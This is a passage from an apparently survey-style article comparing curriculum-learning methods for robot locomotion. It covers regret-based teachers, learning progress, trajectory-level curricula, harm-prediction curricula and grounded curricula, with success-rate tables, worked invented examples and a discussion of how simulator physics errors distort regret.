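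Changing gravity tests a robot's strength more than its footing. The benchmark Gilewicz and colleagues used to measure the value of an easy start is closer to ordinary walking, with slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs, on types of terrain that none of the methods used in training.

| Robot | Domain randomization | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL | Hand-designed curriculum |
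|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 53% | 50% | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Go1 | 30% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 46% |
| Go2 | 20% | 10% | 24% | 33% | 28% |
| Barkour | 22% | 27% | 37% | 38% | 43% |
| Spot | 10% | 15% | 10% | 17% | 12% |

ACCEL beat domain randomization on all five robots, by 5 to 16 points. The hand-designed curriculum, which needs no buffer and no regret score, matched or beat ACCEL on three of them.

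The robots cannot see the ground ahead, so they have to feel their way. The value network also receives a grid of 25 terrain heights that the policy doesn't get, so the scores can distinguish two terrains that give the robot the same observations. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the scores in JaxNav were poor because the value network lacked such information.

PAIRED took nearly twice as long to train as the other methods, because its antagonist needs its own simulation. One proposed repair, two-way cloning between the two agents, gave unpredictable results. It produced the best policy on Spot, which succeeded 23 percent of the time, but its policy on Go2 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time.

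Domain randomization trains on random levels at full difficulty, but it was not among the leading methods on those levels for any robot. No method solved more than 5 percent of these levels on Go2, Barkour or Spot, so a student trained only on them gets very little useful practice.

### Kinetix: machines made of simple parts

Regret-based methods did worse on a more varied test. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional simulator that assembles random machines from polygons, circles, joints and thrusters. The agent must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. Depending on the parts, that can mean walking, grasping, driving or playing pinball.

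The generator discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it has no practical way to detect unsolvable ones. In this simulator, neither PLR with the MaxMC score nor ACCEL significantly outperformed domain randomization on the hand-designed test levels, but Sampling for Learnability did at all three level sizes. On the largest levels, policies trained with domain randomization did worse than random actions.

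This fits what Rutherford and colleagues found in JaxNav, where the common regret scores failed and learnability succeeded. It is weaker evidence about robots, since the simulator is two-dimensional and Matthews and colleagues did not design it for transfer to physical machines. They suggest that an agent with this broad training could later be fine-tuned on real tasks. In one simulated example, a car had to back away from its goal to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that task never reached the goal in a billion steps, while the broadly trained agent succeeded about 5 percent of the time without practicing the task and reliably after a little practice.

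### Learning progress instead of regret

For physical legged robots, the standard method is a hand-designed curriculum like the one in the quadruped benchmark. Someone has to order the levels from easy to hard, but Li, Li and Hutter (2026) point out in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that this order may not exist. For example, walking slowly on stairs might be harder or easier than running fast on gravel.

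Their teacher ranks tasks by learning progress, the change in the robot's average return since the last evaluation. If Rⱼ(ζ) is the average return on task ζ at stage j of training,

LPⱼ(ζ) = Rⱼ(ζ) − Rⱼ₋₁(ζ),

and the chance of choosing the task at the next stage is proportional to exp(LPⱼ(ζ)/β). A lower β concentrates training on the tasks with the most progress.

Here is an invented example with β = 1:

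| Task | Best achievable return | Previous return | Latest return | Regret | Learning progress | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walk on flat ground | 9.5 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Fast run on gravel | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 77% |
| Fast climb up steep stairs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 10% |
| Slope the robot is forgetting | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1% |

A regret-based teacher would choose the stairs, where the robot could in principle improve most, while a teacher based on learning progress would choose the gravel, where practice is improving the robot's performance now.

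Learning progress takes less computation to measure because it uses only returns that training already produces. It doesn't require the best achievable return, a second agent or extra episodes for scoring. In the quadruped benchmark, by comparison, methods that replay levels from a buffer used a fifth to a quarter of their simulation steps for scoring.

It also handles two of the problems with regret. On the floor that may be slippery, some regret always remains, but the average return stops changing once the robot has nothing left to learn, so the teacher moves on. The same happens with the door that opens at random, provided the averages cover enough episodes.

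The last two rows show the weakness. A hazard the robot has never managed shows no progress, so it looks the same as an impossible one. A skill the robot is losing gets almost no practice until its return starts to rise again. Using the absolute size of the change would fix the second problem, but Li and colleagues found that this version overreacted to random fluctuations and learned less well.

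Gilewicz and colleagues compared learning progress with the usual regret score, positive value loss, by using each in ACCEL. On familiar kinds of terrain, learning progress did better on Go1 (64 percent against 54) and Barkour (59 against 55). On unfamiliar terrain, positive value loss did better on all five robots, including Barkour (38 against 30) and Spot (17 against 9). One reason may be that a newly edited level has no earlier return to compare with, so its learning progress starts at zero however useful the level might be. Li and colleagues' curriculum avoids this because it uses a fixed list of tasks.

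### Fast walking on the ANYmal D

In their largest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a policy for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on 600 tasks. The tasks combined five ranges of forward speed, six ranges of turning speed, five types of terrain and four grades of difficulty. The hardest stairs had 20-centimetre steps. The policy succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks within 1,500 training iterations. Most of the other curricula had not reached that rate after 3,000.

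PLR was one of those other curricula, and it scored all the tasks about the same. The researchers used the original PLR score, so the result is weak evidence about robust PLR or regret.

The robot ran a second policy, trained to imitate the first while coping with noisy terrain maps. On the physical ANYmal D, it reached 3 metres per second on flat ground and 2.5 on stairs, slopes and gravel. It also turned at up to 3 radians per second, or nearly half a turn each second, on all of these surfaces. Li and colleagues believe these are the highest speeds reached with this robot on rough ground. They tested only the learning-progress policy on the robot, so the results show that it transfers to hardware, but not whether its curriculum beats the others there.

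### Choosing the path as well as the terrain

A robot may climb a platform easily from the front and fail from the side. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, therefore treat each path across a terrain map as a separate task. Their method, TACL, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy tries random paths, and the program records which segments it fails.
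2. A network learns to predict the chance of failure from the heights along a segment, the segment before it and the turn between them.
3. A search moves the points of new paths until the predicted difficulty is close to a target, usually a moderate one.
4. The policy trains on those paths.

TACL targets tasks that the robot sometimes fails, so it resembles learnability more than regret. On a map with obstacles up to 60 centimetres high, its policy completed 94.6 percent of random paths, while a policy trained on random paths completed 35.2 percent.

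Liu and colleagues also compared it with a hand-designed parkour curriculum on the hardest version of four obstacles:

| Obstacle | Hand-designed, after 5,000 training epochs | Hand-designed, after 50,000 | TACL, after 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 96% |
| Parkour course | 81% | 62% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 96% |

At the end of training, TACL averaged 84 percent on these courses and the hand-designed curriculum averaged 66 percent. But the hand-designed curriculum had averaged 86.5 percent after a tenth of the training, before its policy overfit to the fixed paths it practised on, so a developer who stopped early would have done as well with it as with TACL. The evidence for TACL is stronger when the robot approaches steps from varied directions. On steps no higher than those used in training, it succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared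 with 59 percent for the hand-designed curriculum.

These rates come from simulation. For a physical test, the researchers trained a second policy to copy the first using input from a depth camera, then ran the second policy on a Unitree Go2.

Language models can also write the obstacle courses, as in *Eurekaverse* (2024). Gilewicz and colleagues note that its developers, like those of other terrain curricula, chose their own baselines, and that nobody had compared it with the regret-based methods under the same conditions.

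### Practising where harm is likely

The most informative hardware test for hazards uses a teacher that searches for harm directly. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) comes from ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robots. It trains a network to predict, at each moment, the harm that lies ahead of the robot. Harm here means tilting too far, folding the legs too close to the body, or hitting something with a thigh or lower leg.

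The network predicts 32 possible values for the total harm, and the program averages the worst two. The robot then practices more on the terrains and random events with high averages. The reward, which already included penalties for falls and collisions, stays the same. In simulation, the priorities take effect only after an ordinary terrain curriculum has reached its hardest level, which gives the robot time to learn to walk first.

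On one of the harder simulated mixtures of terrain, this policy failed in 4.8 percent of episodes. The figures were 6.2 percent with learning progress, 7.7 with the original form of PLR and 8.8 with the standard terrain curriculum. The researchers then had physical ANYmal D robots cross a 25-centimetre step 300 times for each of three curricula:

| Curriculum | Crossings with a lower-leg collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 |
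|---|---|---|
| Standard terrain curriculum | 26 | 31 |
| Learning progress | 29 | 14 |
| Predicted harm | 11 | 29 |

The policy trained on predicted harm had the fewest lower-leg collisions in all three training runs. But it scuffed its feet twice as often as the learning-progress policy, and the definition of harm didn't include foot scuffs. Ovinnikov and colleagues interpret this as the robot shifting contact to a part of the leg where contact wasn't penalized. This kind of teacher reduces the harms its designer lists but may not reduce others.

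The robot hit a lower leg in 33 of 50 trips up and down a staircase with the standard policy and in none with the new policy. Its speed was about the same with both. The researchers did not run PLR on hardware in either test.

### Wheels, arms and spoken instructions

The closest work to a regret-based teacher tested on hardware used a wheeled robot. *VertiSelector* (Xu, Pan and Xiao, 2024) replays steep, uneven terrain where the policy's predictions had large errors, much as the original PLR does. Xu, Pan and Xiao report a 23 percent improvement in success rate and ran the policy on a physical four-wheeled vehicle.

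There is even less evidence for arms than for legs. In these experiments, only two-dimensional machines in Kinetix grasp anything. None of the studies used hazards that a teacher had picked for high regret to train a policy that follows instructions in ordinary language. Evidence from walking may not carry over to robot arms, because gripping an object depends on small details of friction and contact that simulators often get wrong.

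### When the simulator's physics is wrong

A regret-based teacher compares the student with the best policy in the simulator, not with the best policy in the world:

regret_sim(π, θ) = U_sim(π\*_sim, θ) − U_sim(π, θ)

regret_real(π, θ) = U_real(π\*_real, θ) − U_real(π, θ)

Here π\*_sim and π\*_real are the best policies for the level in the simulator and in reality. Errors in the physics can push the two regrets apart in either direction. In this invented example, the simulated step has an edge that gives a foot impossible grip, and the simulated ramp has too much friction:

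| Level | Best return in simulator | Robot's return in simulator | Regret in simulator | Best real return | Robot's real return | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step with a false grip | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Wet ramp | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −2 | 8 |

The teacher trains the robot on the step, where it can only learn a trick that won't work outside the simulator, instead of on the ramp, where the real robot will slip.

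If the simulator's return is within ε of the real return for every policy on every level, the best return and the student's return are each off by at most ε, so the regret is off by at most 2ε. But the condition has to hold even for policies that exploit a fault in the simulator's physics. The search for the best return tends to find those policies, because a fault that gives a high return in the simulator raises the maximum.

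How much this matters depends on the score used to choose levels. Exact regret is the most vulnerable. PAIRED becomes vulnerable once its antagonist finds the trick. MaxMC becomes vulnerable once the student succeeds with the trick by chance, because the inflated return stays on record as the best. Domain randomization still trains the student on the wrong physics, but faulty returns can't affect which levels it chooses.

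None of these studies tested this argument by comparing a teacher's ranking of levels with the regret of a physical robot. Two experiments come close. The harder tests in the MuJoCo benchmark gave policies motor strengths not seen in training, which resembles one kind of simulator error. ACCEL and robust PLR held up better than domain randomization there, so regret-based training did not make policies more fragile to that kind of error. Even so, ACCEL kept only 39 percent of the best normal score on the hardest test.

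The other experiment concerns teachers that drift towards irrelevant levels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GACL*, extended their grounded curriculum for a wheeled robot to a quadruped in confined spaces. A PAIRED-style teacher designs some of the levels, and the rest are examples from the setting where the robot will work. The table gives success rates in simulation:

| Training method | Wheeled robot | Quadruped |
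|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76% | 72% |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 77% | 74% |
| CLUTR | 77% | 75% |
| GACL without the example levels | 76% | 74% |
| GACL | 82% | 79% |

Without the realistic example levels, the regret-based teacher did no better than the hand-designed curriculum, so mixing in those levels accounted for most of GACL's advantage. However, the "real" examples came from a level generator, and the physics was the same in training and testing. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of irrelevant layouts but not of errors in simulated grip or friction. To test for the effect of such errors directly, researchers could score the same levels in two simulators that model contact differently and count how many top-ranked levels the two have in common.
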